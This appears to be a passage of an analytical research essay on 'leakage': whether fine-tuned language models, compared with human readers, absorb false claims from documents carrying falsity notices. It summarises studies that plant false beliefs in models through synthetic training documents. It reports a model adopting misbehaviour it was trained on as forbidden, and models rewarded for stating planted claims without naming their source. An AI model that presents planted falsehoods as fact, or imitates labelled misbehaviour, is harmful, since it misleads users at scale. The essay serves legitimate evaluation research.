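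After the general warning, the city in the novel has a 50% chance of being right, but it is still by far the best guess, since each of the others has a probability of under 6%. A reader who has to name one city should therefore name it, with or without the warning. In *Learning errors from fiction*, general warnings failed to reduce students' reliance on stories, but that reliance may have been sensible for facts the students didn't know.

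Relying on the story was less sensible for facts readers already knew. Take a reader who gives the Atlantic a 0.1% chance of being the largest of the five oceans. If the novel is 90% accurate and its errors fall evenly on the other four, L is 36 and the probability rises to only about 3.5%. This reader should keep answering "Pacific". Real readers sometimes repeated story errors even about facts they had known with the highest confidence, so they leaked more than they should have by this calculation.

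People seem to use something like the accuracy figure. *More than true or false* describes Brashier and Marsh's proposal that people's intuitive judgments of truth draw on base rates (how often information in general is true), how easily a statement comes to mind, and whether it fits with what they remember. Base rates and consistency can both be used in Bayes' rule. Ease is a poorer guide, because a statement also becomes easier to process when the same unreliable source repeats it.

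An ideal reader would consider whether repeated claims come from independent sources. Two novelists who had independently looked up the capital would raise the odds to 729 to 1. Ten thousand documents that one program wrote from one description count as a single source, and if each carries a credible notice that the claim is false, none of them supports it. The ideal reader's leakage under such a notice is therefore zero or slightly negative however many documents it reads, so people and models can be compared with the ideal reader without matching their exposure.

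The verdict depends on the notice being specific and credible. The short notice that Slocum and colleagues used did not say what was false, but models still took up plausible claims when a longer notice did. Credibility is harder to establish. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, one participant wanted to know who had rated a story as false before deciding whether to trust the rating. A model in training can't check who wrote a notice. But doubt about the notice excuses very little. An ideal reader would show 78% uptake, roughly the rate in the Sheeran test, only if such notices were wrong 78% of the time.

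Gander and colleagues argue that people need to keep memories of fact and fiction apart because acting on facts generally works out better. The calculation suggests a finer distinction than fact versus fiction, since a novel's plot may be worthless as evidence while its geography is quite reliable.

### The argument that models leak unusually

The case against models, compared with people, has three premises:

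1. Marked documents raise a model's uptake almost as much as unmarked ones.
2. In comparable conditions, the frame protects people from much of the rise.
3. The human and model experiments are comparable.

If all three hold, fine-tuned models leak to an unusual degree.

There is fairly good evidence that notices barely lower a model's uptake. Two research teams found this with different models, although egregious claims were an exception in one study and the other has no neutral rates. The effect may extend beyond facts to behavior. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues trained a model on examples of misbehavior labeled as forbidden, and that it adopted the behavior at nearly the same rate as a model trained on the same examples without the label.

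However, one kind of frame did work. Slocum and colleagues summarized the false world, stated that it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. At the top of documents, this instruction completely blocked egregious claims and made models less likely to favor the false world when they read descriptions of both the true and false worlds. In conversations, it blocked every kind of claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training with this instruction changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. So the premise that models ignore frames holds for notices that deny a claim, but not for all frames.

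The evidence that frames protect people is much weaker. A fiction label hardly changed how much the mall story influenced its readers, and general warnings did not help readers of stories with errors. Rapp and colleagues note that warning people after they read has also failed, as has getting them to recall the correct facts just before reading. Wording that casts doubt on a particular claim has a mixed record. A 2019 paper by Stanley, Yang and Marsh is titled "When the Unlikely Becomes Likely: Qualifying Language Does Not Influence Later Truth Judgments", but in the pooled data from Ye and colleagues, such wording almost entirely removed the effect of repetition. The full title of *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* includes the finding that fake news warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time".

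People do better when someone they trust tells them exactly what was false. In *Debriefing works*, participants' average truthfulness rating for fabricated news stories fell from 28.93 in the first session to 20.60 at follow-up, after the researchers debriefed them. The fall was 0.37 standard deviations for stories they had seen before and 0.21 for new ones. Part of the change was therefore general suspicion, but at follow-up participants rated the familiar stories below the new ones, as an ideal reader would. However, the researchers gave this correction after the reading, in person or on their own authority, while a model gets its notice inside the document.

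The premise therefore fails for fiction labels and general warnings. It is plausible for specific falsity notices, but how much protection they give is uncertain. Appel and Maleckar's figure of 0.63 is the closest estimate, although their label did not deny the beliefs they measured.

The comparison between people and models is the weakest part of the argument. No human study uses anywhere near as many documents as models train on. Some study designs would at least remove the other differences. *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* used invented news articles in three versions: one without the false claim (n), one with the claim unchallenged (a), and one in which the claim was followed by a statement about the source's conflict of interest or poor record (f). These articles look more like training documents than a sailing story does. But participants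 read each article once, and the statement discredited the source without saying that the claim was false.

A defender of the argument could answer that a high dose contains more warnings as well as more falsehoods. Penman's 10,000 Sheeran documents each open and close with a notice, so the corpus includes about 20,000 denials. It seems unlikely that a person who read that many would still believe in the gold medal, but nobody has tested this, and the argument needs a measured human rate.

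A narrower argument compares the model with itself instead of with people. The model identifies the claim as false when the marked document is in its prompt, but presents the claim as fact after training on such documents. Training has therefore lost information that the model can use. This supports the conclusion that the model's leakage from training is unusually high compared with its leakage from prompts, and the evidence for this is much better than the evidence for a comparison with people.

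There are two replies to the narrower argument. First, a notice in the prompt is still there when the model answers, so part of the gap may come from having the text at hand. Second, people show a similar gap. When Rapp and colleagues asked participants to correct inaccuracies as they read, the participants made substantially fewer mistakes afterwards. Dreyer likewise reports that readers repeated only 5% of acknowledged errors. People, too, can reject false statements that they take in when reading for the plot. So both people and models show a gap between what they can do and what they do by default, although the model's gap appears even when the notice means it has no checking to do.

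### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the references to the published results. For people, the last column compares ordinary reading with reading while checking the text.

| Result | Human average | Spread among people | Ideal reader | Same reader, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People repeat story errors about obscure facts | Normal | Normal for students, high for young children | Reasonable | Unclear, since checking requires knowledge |
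| People repeat story errors about facts they know | Normal | Normal for students | Error | High |
| Models state plausible claims, or the Sheeran claim, after notices | Higher, but within the margin of error | Within the likely range | Error | High |
| Models state egregious claims after notices | No matching human figure | No matching human figure | Error if f is above n | Less high, because notices lower uptake |

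Comparison with the human average doesn't settle whether the Sheeran result is unusual. If n is zero and no answers were incoherent, relative leakage was 1, with an interval of about 0.90 to 1.10. That is 0.37 above the human average of 0.63, but the interval for the difference, roughly −0.07 to 0.81, includes zero. The comparison also treats belief ratings and quiz answers as the same kind of measurement. The model would look far worse on raw leakage, which could be as high as 78 points, compared with about 36 for readers of a story with a reliable narrator, but the difference in dose could account for the whole gap.

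Comparison with an ideal reader supports a much firmer verdict, on people as well as models. An ideal reader of the Sheeran documents would reject the gold medal claim and still believe that Paris hosted the Olympics. Penman's results suggest that a model could meet this standard. Models trained through Penman's module came close on the held-out invented subjects, although the documents about those subjects carried no notices. The models usually rejected the planted claims, and their scores on related real facts drifted by 0.007, compared with 0.003 after ordinary training.

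### Proposed thresholds

No field has agreed cut-offs for leakage. The ones below are proposals for claims under an explicit, specific falsity notice.

| Reference | Call the leakage unusual if | The threshold would be wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | The notice lowers the log-odds of a false answer less in the model than in people, by the rules of the matched experiment | People and the model saw different notices, or retained different shares of the claims |
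| Spread among people | The model leaks more than 95% of people, after removing chance variation | All the people were students, or each answered only a few questions |
| Ideal reader | Raw leakage is at least 5 points and its 95% interval lies above zero | The notice was vague or hard to believe, or training made the model accept unfamiliar names in general |
| Same model, plain documents | The whole interval for relative leakage lies above 0.8 | Heavy training pushed a close to 100%, or a − n is under 20 points |
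| Same model, marked text in the prompt | Relative leakage is at least 0.5 higher after training | The model could only reject the claim by looking back at the notice |

High relative leakage should not count as unusual when a realistic story has an ordinary fiction label and the claim is unfamiliar. The ideal reader in the example reaches 0.90, and would reach 1 if forced to name a single city. Leakage on facts the reader already knows is a better warning sign. If a model answers a question correctly at least 95% of the time in the neutral condition, a 10-point rise in how often it gives the story's wrong answer would be well beyond what an ideal reader should show, though it might still be normal for people.

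The 0.8 threshold needs an adjustment for dose. On the invented dose curve from earlier, with n at zero, a notice that halves the effect of every document gives

relative leakage = 1 / (2 − a)

This is 0.67 when a is 50% and 0.8 when a is 75%. At 75%, a notice that works moderately well would therefore look as if the model had nearly ignored it. A safer rule is to use a threshold of 0.8 only when a is at most 70%, raise it to 0.9 when a is between 70% and 85%, and draw no conclusion when a is above 85%. A real dose curve could require different numbers.

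This rule is harder to meet in Penman's four tests than it appears from the headline figures. It excludes the Novelists and Mixed tests because a was above 85% in both. In the Sheeran test, a was about 78%, so the threshold is 0.9. The lower end of the interval only just reaches that, and only if n is zero and every answer was coherent. In the dentist test, a was about 70%, and the whole interval is above 0.8 only if n is below roughly 35%. After training on unrelated falsehoods, Sutradhar and Roger's models gave invented names an average probability of 34% of being real, so n for an invented dentist could easily be above or below 35%.

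## Where the human baseline stops being informative

If a matched experiment found that people and a fine-tuned model leak at the same rate under the same notice, that would not show that the model handles marked text much as people do, or that its leakage is nothing to worry about.

### One rate, two causes

A reader who answers "Atlantic" may once have known that the claim came from a story, then forgotten the source and kept the claim. A fine-tuned model may never have learned to connect the notice with the claim. Either process could produce a leakage rate of 20%. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, calls this a familiar problem with accuracy benchmarks, since people and machines can perform similarly for different reasons. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*,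 distinguish between necessary and sufficient mechanisms. Losing track of a source is sufficient to cause leakage, but not necessary.

The cause matters because it determines what would help. Several tests could tell the two causes apart:

| Test | If the source was stored but is now hard to recall | If training never connected notice and claim |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz right after exposure | Low leakage, which rises later | High leakage from the start |
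| Asking which claims carried a notice | Better than chance, at least early on | No better than chance |
| Reminder about the notices before the quiz | False answers fall mainly for marked claims | False answers fall equally for marked and unmarked claims, or not at all |

The reminder test needs unmarked claims as a control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model states 60% of the claims it learned from marked documents and 65% of those it learned from plain ones. The experimenter then tells it that some of its training documents carried notices and that it should disregard those documents. If the rates fall to 30% and 62%, the model can distinguish the claims the notices covered from the rest. If they fall to 45% and 50%, the reminder has only made it less likely to state either kind of claim.

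Slocum and colleagues used a scrutiny instruction that is close to a reminder, because it begins by telling the model that it was just fine-tuned on something false. The instruction hardly lowered uptake of the false claims, but the training documents had presented them as true, so the model had no frame to recall. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on models trained on documents with notices.

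The wording of the questions would matter. Penman trained models to attribute planted content to Redwood Research. The models named that source in nearly all answers to questions about whether the content was real, but in the Sheeran test, whose questions were more mixed, they named it in only 10% of the answers that rejected the claim. A model can therefore have learned a source without mentioning it, so the experimenter has to ask about the source directly.

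The contrast may also oversimplify the human case. Lost source memory can't explain why the older children in Fazio and Marsh's experiment repeated more errors than the younger ones. Some readers may never treat the story form as a reason for doubt, which would make their errors more like the model's.

Equal rates can also fall on different claims. A standard measure of agreement beyond chance is

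κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each get 30 of 100 claims wrong. By chance they would agree, both right or both wrong, on 58% of the claims (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they share 21 errors, they agree on 82%, and κ, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.57. If a model also gets 30 wrong but shares only 12 errors with either reader, κ is 0.14. The model then has the same error rate as the readers but is misled by mostly different claims. A high κ would be weaker evidence of a shared cause, because a plausible falsehood may mislead people and models for different reasons.

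### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

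Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily say a language model's good score may not reflect real ability, but rarely say a bad score may hide it. One of their examples is a study by Lampinen. Earlier researchers had found that people did better than language models on long sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on deeper nesting than anyone had tested in people.

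Leakage experiments would contain the same imbalance if only the human participants learned that the questions were about the real world.

Firestone describes three ways to make such comparisons fairer, and all of them could apply to leakage:

- Give the machine human limits. The model could read the story once and take the quiz from its own notes.
- Give people the machine's limits. Readers could answer a forced choice if the model has to.
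- Use different materials that serve the same purpose. People and the model could get different false claims, each equally implausible to those who are tested on it.

The human side needs just as much scrutiny. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses "anthropofabulation" to mean scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of people. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a familiar caregiver's lap, while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas. Readers of the "fake" mall story did change their beliefs, so it is a similar mistake to find the Sheeran result bizarre on the assumption that no sensible reader would learn from a text marked as false.

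*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses when to excuse errors. If we dismiss people's mistakes as slips, we may have to excuse some of the model's too. If people's mistakes reflect their real ability, a matched comparison should count them. In studies of leakage, the mistakes are what we are measuring, so we should count them for both people and models.

Firestone shows that adjusting a test can also confirm a difference, even though a sceptic can always blame the question format, the learning rate or the wording of the notice and ask for one more adjustment. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees couldn't speak only because of their vocal tracts taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Likewise, nine image classifiers stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same.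 On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best classifier was still not clearly above chance after a million. The task had only two possible answers and used plain images, so few features of the test could explain the failure.

Millière and Rathkopf also accept adjustments only for obstacles that are independent of the ability under test. Experimenters can adjust for a confusing answer format, but not for the absence of the notice during the quiz, because the experiment tests the ability to remember a claim's status without it. Before seeing any results, experimenters can also list the adjustments they will allow and apply the same list to people.

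A fine-tuned model may still have stored the frame without using it in conversation. The probabilities a model gives to different completions can reveal knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a model that couldn't answer a test in the required format but may have shown the relevant ability in these probabilities. An experimenter could give a model trained on Penman's marked documents a new article about Sheeran's gold medal and measure the probability of a notice of denial at the end. If the notice is likely there but not after an ordinary sports report, training did connect it with the claim, but the connection doesn't carry over to conversation.

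Evidence from inside models is mixed, and it comes from documents without notices. Sutradhar and Roger used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect" in its output. These words appeared when fine-tuned models processed false claims from outside their training documents. For the claim the models had trained on, the count was about as low as for true statements, which suggests they did not internally represent it as false. But Slocum and colleagues found that their stricter probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so models may represent a planted claim a little like a supposition. The probe also responded to how normal a text seemed, though this may only reflect the many words for surprise in the planted documents.

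### Conditions without a human counterpart

No participant has spent hundreds of hours reading about one false claim, as a model in effect does. Buckner gives a reason not to make too much of such gaps, which is that we undercount human experience. Each new view of an object can serve as a separate example, and the brain replays experiences during sleep and daydreams. By this reckoning, an infant's ten minutes with a new toy may provide tens of thousands of examples. Buckner is replying to critics of neural networks, who often point out that the Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million matches against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life.

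Readers may also go over a story more often than an observer would count, but replaying one sentence about the Atlantic wouldn't supply new witnesses, arguments and background, as thousands of different documents do. Buckner's argument is also about perception and explicitly sets language aside. Matching people and the model on the effect of plain text reduces the dose problem, but only at doses where the model's uptake is as low as people's. At the doses in the published notice experiments, there may be no human figure to match.

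Penman's module is an even clearer case because it changes the learning signal. The nearest human equivalent might be a tutor who comments on every page, but a reader can ignore a tutor. Nobody can measure how much people would leak if an experimenter edited what each sentence did to their memory. The module does show that a model can be made to retain a frame, and the right baseline for judging how well it works is the same model trained on the same documents without it.

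### The same error in every copy

A developer trains a model once and then runs many copies of it. If the model has absorbed a false claim, every user who asks about it is likely to get the same wrong answer. People who read the same story vary more in what they absorb from it, and an average rate doesn't show this difference.

Take N answers to a question about one randomly chosen claim. If the average rate of false answers is p and the correlation between any two answers is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of false answers is

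√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

In the invented example below, p is always 20% and N is 100. Readers in the second row find half of the claims more misleading than the rest, and repeat 35% of the more misleading claims and 5% of the others. The model has absorbed a fifth of the claims. It states each of these in 90% of conversations and each of the others in 2.5%.

| Invented data | Average rate | ρ | Standard deviation among 100 answers | Chance that most of five answers are false |
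|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, all claims equally misleading | 20% | 0 | 4 | 6% |
| Readers, some claims more misleading | 20% | 0.14 | 15 | 12% |
| Copies of one model | 20% | 0.77 | 35 | 20% |

Asking five people instead of one cuts the risk of error from 20% to 12% in the second row, while asking five copies of the model hardly helps. It may do harm, because users who compare answers will see them agree and take this as confirmation.

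The expected number of false answers is the same in every row. If each false answer does a fixed amount of harm, correlation doesn't change the expected total harm. It matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors, for example when everyone in an organization relies on the same wrong figure and nobody is left to notice. Correlation also has an advantage if a developer finds the error, because they can correct every copy at once, which no one can do for a mistaken belief held by thousands of readers.

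### What a human rate can justify

The human leakage rate describes what readers do, but it doesn't make the same rate acceptable in a model. Buckner, who defends neural networks against unfair comparisons, grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of networks than of people.

A human baseline helps answer questions about how learning works. If people and models both absorb claims from marked text, and the same changes to the text raise or lower leakage in both, the effect may be a general feature of learning from text. If only fine-tuned models absorb the claims, the training procedure probably explains it. A researcher who wants to use a model in place of human readers in a misinformation study also needs human figures, preferably for each claim.

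A developer deciding whether to train a model on marked falsehoods needs a leakage limit that comes from the task. Penman notes that training documents often have to include false claims that the model should recognize or bad behavior that it should identify without imitating. Suppose users ask a million questions a month, 1% of them touch on a marked claim, and the developer can tolerate 50 false answers a month. The limit is then 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. A model that matched people at 10% would produce 1,000 false answers a month, 20 times the limit.

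Showing with 95% confidence that a model's rate of false answers is below a limit of 0.5% takes about 600 independent trials with no errors, because finding no errors in N trials puts the true rate below about 3/N. Asking about one claim 600 times wouldn't be enough, since copies of one model tend to give the same answer. If the model either fully absorbs a claim or rejects it, the developer needs roughly 600 different claims.

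Human performance is arguably a reasonable standard when a model takes over a person's job. If a librarian gives wrong answers 10% of the time and the model does so 5% of the time, the library's visitors are better off on average with the model. But the baseline for that comparison should be a librarian who can consult reference books, not a student who has just read a story about a sea voyage.

### Comparisons within one model

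For many practical questions, other versions of the same model make a better reference than people do.

| Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on marked and on plain documents | How much of the uptake the notice prevents | Unreliable if plain documents have little effect or push uptake close to 100% |
| The same document in the prompt and in training | Whether the model can use the notice at all | The notice is still present in the prompt |
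| Marked and unmarked claims in one training run | Whether training kept the two kinds apart | The claims have to be equally plausible |
| Real and invented names, before and after training | Whether training blurred the line between real and fictional in general | Doesn't measure uptake of the planted claim |
| Answers that name a source and answers that don't | Whether users learn where a claim came from | The model may know the source and not mention it |
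| Different training methods on the same documents | Which method best preserves the frame | May not hold for other models |

A simple uptake rate combines answers that name a claim's source with answers that don't. In experiments with tagged claims, Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as belief only if it relied on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always said where the claim came from. On simple questions, it relied on the claim without naming its source only 9% of the time. After training on documents about 10,000 other claims, the figure was 86%. The same scoring would suit models trained on marked documents, because an answer that attributes the gold medal to a fictional report doesn't mislead anyone.

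None of these comparisons can show whether leakage is unique to language models. They also become less trustworthy when developers train on them. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded their model for using the claims without naming the source. This raised the belief rate further, but they warn that it also makes the evaluations harder to trust. A developer who rewards a model for calling marked claims fictional would have the same problem, since a perfect score might show only that the model had learned when to say "fictional".
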